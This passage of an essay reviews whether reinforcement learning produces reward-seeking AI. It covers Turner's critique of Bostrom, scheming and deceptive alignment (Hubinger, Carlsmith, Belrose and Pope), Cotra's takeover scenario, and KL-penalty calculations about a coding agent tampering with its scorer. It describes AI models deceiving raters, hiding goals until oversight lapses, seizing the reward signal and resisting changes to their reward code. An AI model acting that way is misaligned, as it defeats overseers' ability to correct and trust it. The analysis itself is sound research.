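Suppose the robot happens to collect trash. The gradient is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the trash number and −0.5 for the button number, so the update adds 0.4 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the trash number and subtracts 0.2 from the button number. The probability of collecting trash rises to 1/(1 + e^(−0.4)), or about 0.60, and the probability of pressing the button falls to about 0.40. Pressing the button would have produced ten times the reward, but that reward of 10 does not enter the calculation, because an action that the system has not tried receives no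 direct reinforcement.

If the robot instead happens to press the button first, the same formula adds 0.4 × 10 × 0.5 = 2 to the button number and subtracts 2 from the other, which raises the probability of pressing to about 0.98. So the objection depends on how likely the system is to try the button at all. A system with a one-in-a-million chance of pressing it per episode will probably not do so in 10,000 episodes, while one with a 50/50 chance will do so almost at once.

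The two-action policy also leaves out an indirect effect of reward that is important for language models. The policy has a separate number for each action, whereas a real network uses the same weights in many situations. Rewarding one action can therefore make a related action more probable, even if the system never tried it. For example, a model that learns to flatter one group of raters might then flatter another.

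Turner applies the same reasoning to thoughts. While the robot puts trash away, its network is presumably processing information about trash, and the update strengthens whatever processing led to the action. If the robot later works out that the button causes these updates, it has no particular reason to press the button, since nothing has ever reinforced the pursuit of updates. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" to avoid implying that the agent must find it desirable.

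He adds that the theorems that guarantee optimal behaviour in RL don't apply here, because they require something like trying every action in every situation, and a real system that did this would soon destroy itself. He argues that people also learn partly from reward, but are not forced to travel across the world to take cocaine just because it would be extremely rewarding.

Turner also distinguishes reward maximization from reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend. An OpenAI agent in a boat-racing game kept circling to hit targets and never finished the race. Training had directly rewarded the circling, so the behaviour is not evidence that the agent cared about its score. The fear about advanced AI is instead that a system will decide to pursue the reward signal without having been rewarded for that before. In early 2024 Turner wrote that RL had not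 produced any artificial system that intentionally sought to maximize reward. At that time, companies had not yet released models with long RLVR training.

### A planner chooses differently

A system that plans can choose an action it has never tried. Suppose the robot has a model that predicts the reward of each action, and it picks the action with the highest prediction. If the model has correctly learned that the signal determines the reward, it predicts 10 for pressing the button, and the robot presses it at the first opportunity. If the model has instead learned that reward depends on trash being in the can, it predicts 0 for the button, and the robot keeps collecting trash.

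| System | What it has tried | Reward it predicts for the button | Probability that it presses next |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE policy | Collected trash once | No prediction | 0.40 |
| REINFORCE policy | Pressed the button once | No prediction | 0.98 |
| Planner whose model follows the signal | Never pressed | 10 | 1 |
| Planner whose model follows the trash | Never pressed | 0 | 0 |

The last row is also a problem for Bostrom. One commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* points out that a planner maximizes what it has learned to value, which need not match the reward signal. The agent therefore may or may not want to wirehead, whereas Bostrom's version treats this as certain. The commenter sees a drawback to this correction, which is that it makes the agent's goals harder to identify. For instance, an agent trained on a short-term reward can learn to value outcomes far in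 the future.

Designers can also choose which prediction the planner uses. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter recommend current-RF optimization, where RF stands for reward function. The agent scores each future it predicts with its current reward function. Suppose the robot considers rewriting its reward code so that standing still earns 10. An ordinary reward maximizer would count those future 10s in favor of the rewrite. An agent that follows the principle would predict a future with no trash in the can, score it at 0, and leave the code alone. By Omohundro's argument, it might still resist anyone who tried to change that code, including its designers. But explicit planning leads an agent to rewrite its own reward code in this way only if the planner counts whatever reward will be recorded later.

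Defenders of Bostrom use the difference between planners and REINFORCE to argue that Turner criticized him for something he didn't say. Bostrom was describing agents that build an evaluation function, keep updating it from experience and look far ahead. RLHF on a chatbot doesn't do any of these things in the same sense. A commenter on Turner's side replies that REINFORCE was already 22 years old when *Superintelligence* appeared.

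Bostrom's explanation fits the agents he describes much better than it fits REINFORCE. But his sentence covers a range of methods and uses the word "typically", and it is wrong as a general statement about RL. Even for the agents he describes, he assumes that their estimates will keep tracking the reward signal in situations they have never encountered, such as holding the reward button themselves.

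### Whether AlphaZero pursues its reward

Turner and the writer Gwern Branwen disagree at length about AlphaZero in the comments on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, even though its use of tree search should make it an easy case. Gwern argues that the search converges on the true result of the game, because with enough simulations every branch would end in a real win, loss or draw, and the network's errors would no longer matter. He sees the network as a cache of approximate answers that saves the search some work. He also mentions that Go programs with this kind of search used to give up territory when they were ahead to make a narrow win safer, as we would expect if they were maximizing the chance of a win rather than some rule of thumb about territory.

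Turner answers that a search guided by a learned evaluator may optimize for something that correlated with reward in training, such as winning or capturing pieces, rather than for the reward signal itself. He would call a planning agent reward-driven if most of its strength came from using the actual reward in its search, and he notes that AlphaZero still played very well without its search.

AlphaGo Zero was more than 2,000 Elo points weaker without search, which supports Gwern more than Turner on how much the search contributes. But the ratings don't show what the search was maximizing. In most positions it stopped long before the end of the game, so it mainly compared the network's estimates, though near the end it reached real results. Turner is therefore right that the program spent most of each game maximizing a learned estimate, though Gwern is right about what unlimited search would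 do.

How such a program plays chess or Go doesn't show whether it would wirehead. The reward is the result of the game, and the program's moves can't affect the computer that records it. Turner's own test is whether an agent would take the reward without completing the task, and AlphaZero never faces that choice. A perfect player would make the same moves whether it was playing for the reward or for the win.

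In the same discussion, AI researcher Beren Millidge describes the difference more usefully as one between direct and amortized optimization. Direct optimization compares options against an objective each time a decision comes up. Amortized optimization trains a network beforehand to go straight from a situation to an answer that usually scores well. A REINFORCE policy is amortized. It raises reward in the same sense that a language model reduces its prediction error, without evaluating the objective at any step. AIXI is purely direct, while AlphaZero combines direct search with an amortized network.

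Millidge expects advanced systems to combine the two kinds of optimization as well, and he thinks most of the danger comes from that combination. Turner doubts that direct optimization is the future, because it has not worked at scale, and he asks what would change that. The distinction is hard to apply to language models, because we can't tell from a coding agent's transcript which kind of optimization produced its plans.

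A model-free method can also train a network that adapts by itself. For example, a network could be trained on thousands of short games with two levers, where the rewarded lever keeps changing and the network receives its recent rewards as input. The best policy is to switch levers after a few failures. Once the network has learned this, it will follow the reward to the other lever even if its weights never change again. Gwern makes the general point with evolution, which can't plan but produced animals that can. So a network trained with REINFORCE may aim at reward even though REINFORCE itself never does.

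### Whether training selects for aiming at reward

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, agrees with part of Turner's account but not with his conclusion. In the first comment on *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argues that if a system has a sophisticated understanding of the world, choosing the actions it expects to lead to reward will tend to score better than trying to complete the task, so training should come to favour it. This version of the argument requires a network capable of both kinds of behaviour and a reward that differs a little from the task, but it doesn't require a reward model or search written into the program.

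Turner had tried to answer this in the essay. He says that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training equally favours seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red objects. He also points out that evolution selected people for the number of their descendants, and most people don't make that their aim in life. Christiano finds the comparison with evolution weak, because human brains do much more than search for behaviour that gets high reward.

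The example of the red object holds only if the reward matches the task perfectly, which Christiano calls an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, points out that this condition fails with human raters, because a model can almost always do slightly better by considering which answer the person will rate highest.

The REINFORCE formula, with the two dispositions as its two actions, gives a rough idea of the effect of a small difference in reward. If aiming at reward earns 1.00 on average and aiming at the task earns 0.98, then with α = 0.4 and average updates, a disposition to aim at reward that begins at 1 per cent reaches 99 per cent after about 13,500 updates. If it begins at one in a million, it takes about 62 million updates. If the two earn the same, the average update is zero and the proportions have no tendency to change. Christiano's argument is strong when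 the reward has regular errors and the system already has some tendency to think about reward, while Turner's is strong when the errors are rare or that tendency is almost absent.

Steven Byrnes adds in the same thread that reward and task completion might go together so closely early in training that the system comes to want to complete the task. If it understands how training works by then, it could avoid situations in which it would learn to want reward instead. Turner thinks people rarely wirehead for the same reason. Someone who cares about their dog can foresee that wireheading would make them stop caring, so they have a reason to refuse.

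### Which of the four assumptions the argument needs

The claim that RL leads to reward maximizers exists in several versions, and they rely on different assumptions.

| Version | Blank start | Reward-only goals | Explicit planning | Continued learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Not for the conclusion | Yes, by definition | Yes | Yes, it updates its beliefs |
| Bostrom | No | Yes | Yes, at least in effect | Useful for discovering the option |
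| Cohen and colleagues | No | Yes, it learns its goal from reward | Yes | Yes, it runs experiments |
| Christiano's selection argument | No | No, reward only has to favour one disposition | No built-in search, but it must foresee what will score well | During training only |

None of these arguments depends on training from scratch. A planner that maximizes predicted reward will do so regardless of what it learned from first. The 2016 version of AlphaGo, for example, learned from human games before its RL began. Those games helped it choose which moves to consider, but its search still looked for moves that would win.

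Starting from human text might even remove one of Turner's reasons for doubt. His robot has never had a thought about reward that training could strengthen, but a language model has been trained on text about rewards, graders and RL before its first RL update. In the calculation above, the tendency to aim at reward may therefore start well above one in a million. Turner wrote in 2022 that pretraining a language model and then using it in RL changes the starting point in a way he had not yet tried to analyze.

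The first three versions rely mainly on explicit planning, and they assume that the planner maximizes the reward that someone will later record. This is a strong form of the assumption that the system's only goal is reward. A system that also cares about the trash, or about the people who want it collected, has a reason to leave the button alone, and the strength of that reason depends on its other values.

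Continued learning matters in a more limited way. An agent that doesn't yet know what the button does has to learn this while it acts, though notes or a long context may be enough. A planner that already knows could press the button with its weights frozen. A released model usually receives no reward, so it has no signal to seize unless its developers keep scoring it, though it could still try if it wrongly believed they did. The argument therefore fits a coding agent during RLVR training much better than the same agent after release, because in training a program records a score and the agent may be able to reach the files that the program checks.

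Turner's objection implies that a trained system won't automatically have reward as its goal, but the system could still seek control of the button. In a footnote to the essay, Quintin Pope says an AI would probably want that control to stop people from using the button to change its values. He classes this as convergent power-seeking, not reward-seeking. The robot that only wants trash in the can would then have Omohundro's reason to protect its goal, and the danger would depend on which goals training gave it.

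## Arguments from the goals that training leaves in a network

A later family of arguments is about what a system might pursue if it doesn't pursue reward. These arguments can accept Turner's point that reward mainly scales the updates to a network. They claim that training leaves a network with goals that correlated with a high score during training but may not afterwards, and that developers can't easily choose or identify these goals.

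### The evolution analogy

Yudkowsky's main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured genes only by how many copies they left, yet it produced people who want good food, company and status, and who use contraception. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), he concludes that training a system hard on an exact objective does not by itself give the system that objective. His argument is older than modern deep learning, since he wrote in 2007 that organisms carry out adaptations and don't maximize their fitness.

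Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restate it in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), using sweetness as one example. For our ancestors, a sweet taste was a good sign that food was rich in energy, so selection favoured people who liked it. Much later, people invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. Someone who knew only what selection had favoured would hardly have predicted that we would make it. More generally, Yudkowsky and Soares expect such surprises because there are many ways to perform well in training.

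This argument doesn't depend on a reward maximizer, and Turner used the same comparison with evolution to argue against expecting one. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he also criticizes people who liken machine learning to evolution without showing that the two share the relevant mechanism. These positions are compatible, because one counterexample is enough to show that selecting for something needn't produce a creature that wants it. Predicting that AI systems will have goals harmful to us requires a much closer similarity between evolution and machine learning.

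The analogy between evolution and training is weakest for pretraining, which comes first. Evolution had no examples to copy and selected organisms only by whether they survived and bred, so it is more like RL from scratch than like pretraining. If the analogy holds for pretraining too, the network will have picked up whatever helped it to predict, rather than the goal of predicting accurately. Since it was predicting people, some of what it picked up may well resemble human motives. The analogy is still a reason to doubt that a network will have exactly the goals its developers trained it for, but a weaker reason to expect goals that no human would have.

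Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object to the idea of a hidden inner goal. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument that natural selection can't favour frogs that aim at flies over frogs that aim at little black dots, because both catch the same flies. Belrose and Pope reply that there is no exact inner goal to get right. Selection only has to produce a frog that behaves well in the situations it is likely to meet, and they think the same is true of training. But animals can also meet things their ancestors never did, as humans did with sucralose. If someone threw black pellets into the frog's pond, it would matter what the frog snapped at, whatever we called its goal. So the objection holds only to the extent that training resembles the situations a powerful system later encounters.

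### Learned optimizers

In 2019, Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk and colleagues turned the analogy into an argument about machine learning in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because it doesn't search for anything. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, is an optimizer, and it may produce a network that is also an optimizer. The network's own objective can then differ from the one its developers trained it on.

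Suppose developers train a network to find the exits of mazes, and every exit in training has a green sign. A network that searches for exits and one that searches for green signs will score equally well, as in Turner's example of the red object. In a building with green signs on the cupboards, the network that searches for green signs will navigate competently to a cupboard.

Hubinger and his co-authors also described how such a network might behave well on purpose. It would have to care about what happens after the current update, understand that training selects it for a particular objective, and expect the threat of modification to end. It would then have a reason to act as though it shared the training objective until that threat had passed. They called this deceptive alignment, which is now usually called scheming.

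This reasoning doesn't require RL or random starting weights, but it does require a strong form of explicit planning, in which the network searches for what scores well on a goal of its own. Belrose and Pope doubt that even such a search would make the system as a whole pursue that goal. They imagine a hospital planner that prompts a language model for N operation plans, uses a classifier to estimate each plan's risk of leading to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. What the planner does depends on the plans the language model tends to generate as well as on the classifier. If the language model produces some strange plan once in a million attempts, the chance that the plan appears at least once is about 0.01 per cent in 100 attempts and about 63 per cent in a million.

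Belrose and Pope expect that even with an enormous N, the planner would find plans that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. There is no reason for a classifier that learned from past medical plans to give its best score to blackmailing the hospital administrator. The argument is good for a planner whose source of proposals stays fixed, but RL changes that source. If engineers kept retraining the language model on the plans the planner selected, rare plans could become common, much as AlphaZero's network learned to propose the moves its search had chosen. A hospital that never operates is also a bad result, even if no part of the system schemed to cause it.

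### The counting argument for scheming

The conditions for deceptive alignment describe how a network could scheme, but they don't show that training is likely to produce a schemer. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines the arguments that training is likely to do so. It defines a schemer as a model that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or other AIs. Such a model needs situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and how people are training it. It also needs a goal that extends beyond the episode, roughly the period over which training pushes it to do well. Finally, performing well has to be a useful way of gaining power, for instance because it stops training from changing the model's goal.

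Carlsmith sets the argument out with an example in which developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during an episode. It goes roughly like this:

1. Consider every model that would get a high reward in training.
2. The ones that aren't schemers need fairly specific goals. They might want gold coins during the episode, something that almost always accompanies those coins, or the reward itself.
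3. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal. Whether it wants paperclips, staples or happiness over all of time, it has a reason to collect the coins now.
4. There are therefore more high-scoring schemers than high-scoring models of other kinds.
5. So, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith doubts the last step, which treats gradient descent as if it picked at random from the high-scoring models. Someone whose neighbourhood has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one may still eat Mexican food because he likes it better, and gradient descent may likewise favour a less common kind of model. Carlsmith uses a made-up ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ schemer goals to each non-schemer goal to show how quickly selection can outweigh numbers. If each step of gradient descent can halve the range of possible goals, 100 steps devoted to avoiding schemers would cancel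 that advantage, and he understands that a large training run might have more than a million steps.

He gives more weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still get a high reward, so without a good account of why training would avoid this, he thinks the possibility deserves substantial weight. He admits that the argument is unprincipled and informal. It still depends a little on the number of goals, because he wouldn't give the same weight to the possibility of a model that games its training only so that its developers get a raise. Overall, he puts the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for a goal-directed, situationally aware model that is somewhat better than human, if developers train it with standard pretraining and then RLHF on varied, long, real-world tasks.

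### The overfitting parallel and Hubinger's reply

Belrose and Pope answer with an argument of the same form whose conclusion is false. A network overfits when it learns its training examples but gives bad answers to new ones. A network that generalizes well must compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything outside its training set. By this reasoning, we should expect training to produce networks that overfit, because more functions overfit than generalize well.

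Belrose and Pope give the example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. About 10^430,096,561 functions give the right answers to all 992 training problems, and nearly all of them fail on new problems. The network still generalized, even though networks can represent functions that fail in this way. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do well on the training data and badly on other data. Those networks reached near-perfect training accuracy but did no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training passed close to networks like these and ended at one that was 98.5 per cent accurate on new data.

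Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour one. Its results depend on how we divide up the possibilities, so we could even give any event a probability of 50 per cent, since it either happens or it doesn't. They reject the hazy version of the argument on the same grounds, since many machine-learning researchers once had a similar hazy expectation of overfitting.

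Hubinger agreed, in the comments on their essay, that counting functions this way is invalid. But according to an update Turner added to *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Hubinger said that his own count had always been over parameterizations, or had to do with a probability distribution over bit strings. A parameterization is one setting of all the weights, and many settings can compute the same function. A function that more settings produce gets more of the probability.

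Bit strings illustrate the difference. Suppose we fill a long tape with random bits and run whatever program is written at the beginning. Shorter programs are more probable, as in AIXI's formula. A program that stores the 992 training answers in a table needs about 14,000 bits for the answers alone, while a program that uses a general rule for addition can be much shorter. There are a vast number of ways to fill in the answers outside the training set, but writing them down also takes bits, so their number gives tables no advantage. This way of counting therefore favors a program that adds, so the overfitting parallel doesn't refute it.

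A bias toward short programs doesn't automatically predict a schemer. Having many possible goals doesn't by itself make a schemer more likely under this bias, because some schemer must have a shorter program than the alternatives. Carlsmith discusses an analysis by Hubinger in which every model has the same knowledge and the same planning procedure, so that only the length of the goal differs. A schemer can then have the shortest goal that leads to scheming. Carlsmith doubts that this makes its program much shorter, because all the models need detailed concepts of honesty, reward and human values, and a goal only has to point to one of the concepts a model already has. With a million concepts to choose from, pointing to one takes about 20 bits. A schemer must also do extra reasoning, such as checking whether it has a real chance to escape, and Carlsmith guesses that this disadvantage outweighs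 the benefit of a simpler goal.

Turner replies that a distribution over bit strings has nothing to do with neural networks, and that nobody understands the space of weights well enough to do Hubinger's count. Hubinger accepts the second point. Nobody has done the count, so Hubinger's reply preserves the form of the argument without establishing its conclusion. But the success of ordinary generalization isn't specific evidence against scheming, because a schemer would also do well on new problems of the familiar kind and would behave differently only when it saw a real opportunity.

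### What the two sides assume about the start of training

Counting over settings of the weights suits a network that starts from random weights. Carlsmith mentions work by Chris Mingard suggesting that random weights tend to produce simple functions, and that training roughly picks the functions that fit the data from this initial distribution. But RL on a language model starts from the weights that pretraining left, which are far from random. Suppose 1,000 possible goals would lead to scheming and 10 would not. If all are equally likely, the probability of a schemer is 99 per cent. If pretraining makes each of the 10 a thousand times as likely as each of the 1,000, the probability falls to 9 per cent. Nobody has measured the real numbers, so this example only shows how much the strict count depends on where training starts.

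The starting point also matters to Carlsmith's other arguments, which concern the path that training takes. If a model comes to understand its training while its goal is still slightly wrong, gradient descent could fix the goal, or it could turn the model into a schemer, which would score well in order to gain power later. Because so many goals would lead to scheming, Carlsmith worries that one of them may be the closest to the model's current goal. But if the model's motives are a mix of habits that already point roughly the right way, adjusting them may be easier than redirecting them all towards long-term power. Habits learned from human text could strengthen this second argument, provided they are the right habits.

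Wheaton's main argument in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* is that scheming is very unlikely if a model understands what its developers want before it becomes significantly goal-directed. Pretraining followed by RL may well produce that order, since a model can learn from text what people want before RL trains it to pursue anything for long.

Belrose and Pope's overfitting argument doesn't depend on human text, because small networks that start from random weights generalize too. Their view of goals depends more on human text. They hold that virtually all AIs, including those trained with RL, learn to mimic some distribution of data, so we can predict an AI's goals from the behaviour in that data. People produced the behaviour in pretraining data, but in RL the model produces it, and the reward determines which of its attempts the model learns from. Turner accordingly limits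 his conclusion to pretraining with light RLHF. When a commenter asked about very long RL training that rewards outcomes, he agreed that it could be a very bad idea and wrote, "You train for agency, you might well get agency". He added that it still wasn't obvious to him that this leads to disaster by default.

### Two arguments about pretrained models

Two of the best-known versions of these arguments, both from 2022, describe a large pretrained network, not one trained by RL from scratch. Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, imagines a company called Magma training a network called Alex to do research at a computer. Alex first learns to predict text, video and other data, and then to imitate what a person would do at the computer, so that it no longer produces random keystrokes. Magma applies RL only after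 these two stages, on tasks ranging from mathematics puzzles and games to software and business advice. Cotra writes that Magma trains Alex "from scratch", by which she means that Magma doesn't reuse an earlier model.

Cotra's argument begins with mistakes in the reward, which arise because human raters have biases and gaps in their knowledge. A model that can predict what raters will believe can sometimes score better by deceiving them. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex, the model in her scenario, in the 1400s, Alex would have received more reward for hiding that the Earth goes round the Sun. Safety training that catches some deceptions teaches Alex to avoid those it expects people to catch. Magma, the company that trains Alex, later runs huge numbers of copies in the real world. People can no longer follow what the copies do, and taking control becomes the best way to secure reward.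 Cotra allows that Alex might want things other than reward, as humans want things other than genetic fitness despite being selected for it, but thinks control would serve most of those goals too. She concludes that takeover is more likely than not if companies race to build the most powerful models they can, this kind of training scales far enough, and safety efforts stay basic.

Cotra treats pretraining as a source of the model's knowledge. In the essay's *Appendices*, she considers the objection that a model might learn early on that cheating is wrong, as children learn not to steal, and continue to avoid cheating even when it could get away with it. She replies that Alex is not like a young child when RL begins. It may have already read many papers about RL, and it "may latch onto the policy of maximizing reward nearly immediately". Wheaton is reassured by the idea that a model will understand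 its developers' wishes early, but Cotra worries that the same reading will also teach it about reward.

Cotra says much less about motives learned by imitation. She thinks Alex is more likely to end up wanting to help people than wanting paperclips, because helping would earn reward early in RL. She doesn't consider that Alex might already have learned to be helpful by imitating Magma's employees. This is a gap, although one of her other arguments gets stronger if Alex is like a person. Some researchers infer that most models won't be psychopaths because most people aren't. Cotra answers that a population wouldn't need to be psychopathic to rebel against people who had near-absolute control over it and didn't share its values.

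In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (published in 2024, first released in 2022), Ngo, Chan and Mindermann explicitly assume that developers pretrain a single large model and then fine-tune it with model-free RL on a wide range of computer tasks, using a reward function learned from human feedback. For simplicity, they also assume that training stops before deployment, whereas in Cotra's scenario Magma keeps training Alex after deployment.

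"The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective" draws on pretraining in its discussion of situational awareness. Models trained on internet text can describe neural networks and how people use them, and a 2023 version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85 per cent of a set of questions about its own architecture and training. A model with such knowledge could exploit errors in its reward only where it predicts that its supervisors won't notice. Penalties for the exploits they do notice might then teach it to be subtler.

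Ngo and colleagues mostly leave pretraining out of their discussion of goals. They say that a policy plans towards internally represented goals if it represents outcomes and predictions of which actions lead to them, and consistently uses both to pick actions that it predicts will lead to outcomes it favours. This is looser than the 2019 definition, because it doesn't require an explicit search. They note that a language model might acquire goals just by mimicking people who have them, but "for simplicity" they then focus on a deep RL policy. Much of their evidence comes from systems that learned without human text, such as a network that learned to play Capture the Flag and has neurons that respond when an opponent takes its flag. They also cite AlphaZero, in which researchers found human chess concepts such as king safety. This evidence shows that networks can represent outcomes that matter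 to a task, but not how RL changes goals that a model has already learned from people.

### Which arguments a start in human text weakens

| Argument | What it needs from the start of training | Effect of a start in human text |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution analogy | Nothing, for the claim that goals will differ from the objective; a process like evolution, for the claim that they will be alien | Weakens only the claim that they will be alien |
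| Learned optimizers | Nothing | Leaves the possibility alone, but may change which goals are likely |
| Strict counting argument | Equal chances for all high-scoring models | Weakens it greatly |
| Hazy counting argument | No good reason to expect training to avoid schemers | Weakens it if the text supplies such a reason |
| Deception that earns more reward (Cotra, Ngo and colleagues) | A model that can learn what its supervisors will notice | Leaves the incentive alone and supplies the knowledge earlier |

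AI Frontiers describes the classic arguments as treating an AI's goal as a random draw from all possible goals. Of the arguments in this family, only the strict counting argument fits that description, and Carlsmith himself doesn't accept it as it stands. The argument in the last row of the table depends on mistakes in the reward, which developers can make regardless of what the network learned beforehand.

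The two-disposition calculation from the discussion of Christiano gives a rough idea of how much a better starting point helps. If human text lowered the starting share of a deceptive disposition from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, the same small advantage in reward would need about 630,000 updates instead of 13,500 to have the same effect. Training might end before then, but the reward would still favour deception. If honesty and deception earned exactly the same reward, what the model had learned from human text would determine which one prevailed.

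## How a starting point in human text changes the arguments

Many developers who use RLHF subtract a penalty from the reward as the model moves away from its starting point. With that penalty, a short formula gives the best trade-off between the human-text prior and the reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write the quantity that training maximizes as

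(average of r(x)) − β × KL(π, π₀).

Here x is a complete output, such as an answer, and r(x) is its reward. The model in training is π, and the model before RL is π₀. The KL divergence, KL(π, π₀), is the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over the outputs that π produces. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and large if π often does things that π₀ almost never did. The positive number β sets the price of each unit of divergence. The policy that maximizes this quantity is

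π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where exp is the exponential function and Z is the sum of π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) over all outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same result for everything an agent does in an episode. The proof rewrites the quantity above as a constant minus β times the divergence between π and π*, which is zero only when the two are equal.

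Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence. The starting model supplies the prior probability of each output, and the reward acts as the evidence.

### A coding agent with three options

Suppose a coding agent can make an honest attempt at a task, take a shortcut that passes most of the tests, or tamper with the program that scores it. The starting model does these with probabilities 0.9, 0.0999 and 0.0001, and they earn rewards of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0. The formula then gives these shares:

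| | Honest attempt | Shortcut | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 90% | 10% | 0.01% |
| β = 0.5 | 83% | 17% | 0.03% |
| β = 0.1 | 31% | 69% | 0.5% |
| β = 0.02 | under 0.001% | 4% | 96% |

Tampering earns the most reward, but the prior gives it a probability of only 1 in 10,000, so an agent that always tampered would incur a penalty of β × log(10,000). At β = 0.5 that penalty is 4.6, far more than the reward of 1, and the prior restrains the agent. At β = 0.02 it is only 0.18, less than the 0.2 that tampering gains over the shortcut, so a weak enough penalty lets the agent tamper despite the prior.

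Improving the prior has a limited effect. In this example, tampering overtakes the shortcut when β falls to about 0.029. If pretraining had made tampering 100,000 times rarer, it would still overtake the shortcut at about 0.011. Correcting the reward works better, because if the scorer gave tampering 0, tampering would not be the most common choice at any value of β.

The size of the reward also matters, because r and β enter the formula only as the ratio r/β. If the reward for tampering were 10 instead of 1, the probability of tampering would exceed 99.9 per cent even at β = 0.5. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a KL penalty does not protect against heavy-tailed errors in the reward, which are occasionally enormous. A test with a maximum reward of 1 avoids this particular problem.

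The formula describes the end point of ideal training, which real runs only approach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from its starting point. So β is best read here as a measure of how far developers let RL go. The formula also gives only how often each behaviour occurs. An agent that tampers 96 per cent of the time might want a high score, or it might have a habit that RL made common, so the formula doesn't settle the dispute between Bostrom and Turner.

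### A model of people is not the people themselves

The prior of 1 in 10,000 could be right even if nobody in the training text tampered that often. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model that predicts people has to assign some probability to things they would never do, because the text doesn't show how they would act in situations it doesn't cover. Simple behaviour should get more of this probability than complex behaviour. If one of these behaviours scores well, RL can then find it and make it common.

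Their theorem concerns an ideal predictor that, like AIXI, gives shorter programs more weight. After an unprecedented event, some policy can get nearly the maximum reward while staying close to the predictor in KL divergence. The upper limit on that divergence depends mainly on how short a program can describe the goal and the event, and not directly on the amount of human data. More data makes simple unprecedented events scarcer, but extremely slowly.

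Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. Mixtral played a student, and they used RL to train a copy of it to play the teacher. The reward was a second program's score for how positive the student's replies were. They limited the teacher's total divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 units per conversation. Switching completely to a behaviour with prior probability p uses log(1/p) units, so a limit of 10 lets the teacher always do something that the original model would do once in 22,000 conversations.

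With 20 units, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, worth 0.5. With 10 units, the teacher moved towards silence with moderate success. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. GPT-3.5 chose the original model's transcripts over the 20-unit teacher's in 89 per cent of comparisons.

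A silent teacher is harmless, and no real network is the ideal predictor that the theorem assumes. But the experiment supports the main step of the argument, that a model can stay close to a prediction of what people would do while doing something people hardly ever do. Cohen and colleagues prefer to keep the agent close to an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure what a person would do, though nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

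### Training without the penalty

Many RLVR recipes have no KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025) drops it as unnecessary, on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning may move far from its starting point anyway. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert gives GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3 as more recent examples. In TMax, a recipe for command-line agents that he worked on, a small penalty made collapses in training less severe but also lowered the reward, so the final version has none. In *APO* (2025), however, the model trained without the penalty was ahead at most steps on a test of mathematical reasoning about images but later got worse, while the model trained with it kept improving.

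Without the penalty, the best policy no longer depends on the starting model. Korbak and colleagues show that this policy puts all its probability on the outputs with the highest reward, so in the example above the agent would always tamper. The human-text prior can still affect a real run's result, because training starts from the pretrained weights and uses only the outputs the model samples.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues point out in *The Invisible Leash* (2025) that a network like this gives a positive probability to every output it is allowed to produce, but many outputs are too rare ever to appear. If a behaviour has probability s, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. If the probability of tampering is 1 in 10,000, that chance is about 10 per cent in 1,000 attempts and over 99.9 per cent in 100,000. The prior may therefore keep tampering out of a short run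 completely but give little protection in a long one. One success doesn't make tampering common, but RL can then reinforce it.

Learning from its own attempts also keeps a model closer to where it started. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a small network to classify handwritten digits as even or odd. They accepted any even digit as an answer for an even one, so many different sets of answers were equally good. RL tended to find a set near the network's original behaviour, while supervised fine-tuning could pull the network towards whatever labels the researchers had chosen. RL did this without a penalty for moving away from the original behaviour, because it reweights outputs that the network already produces.

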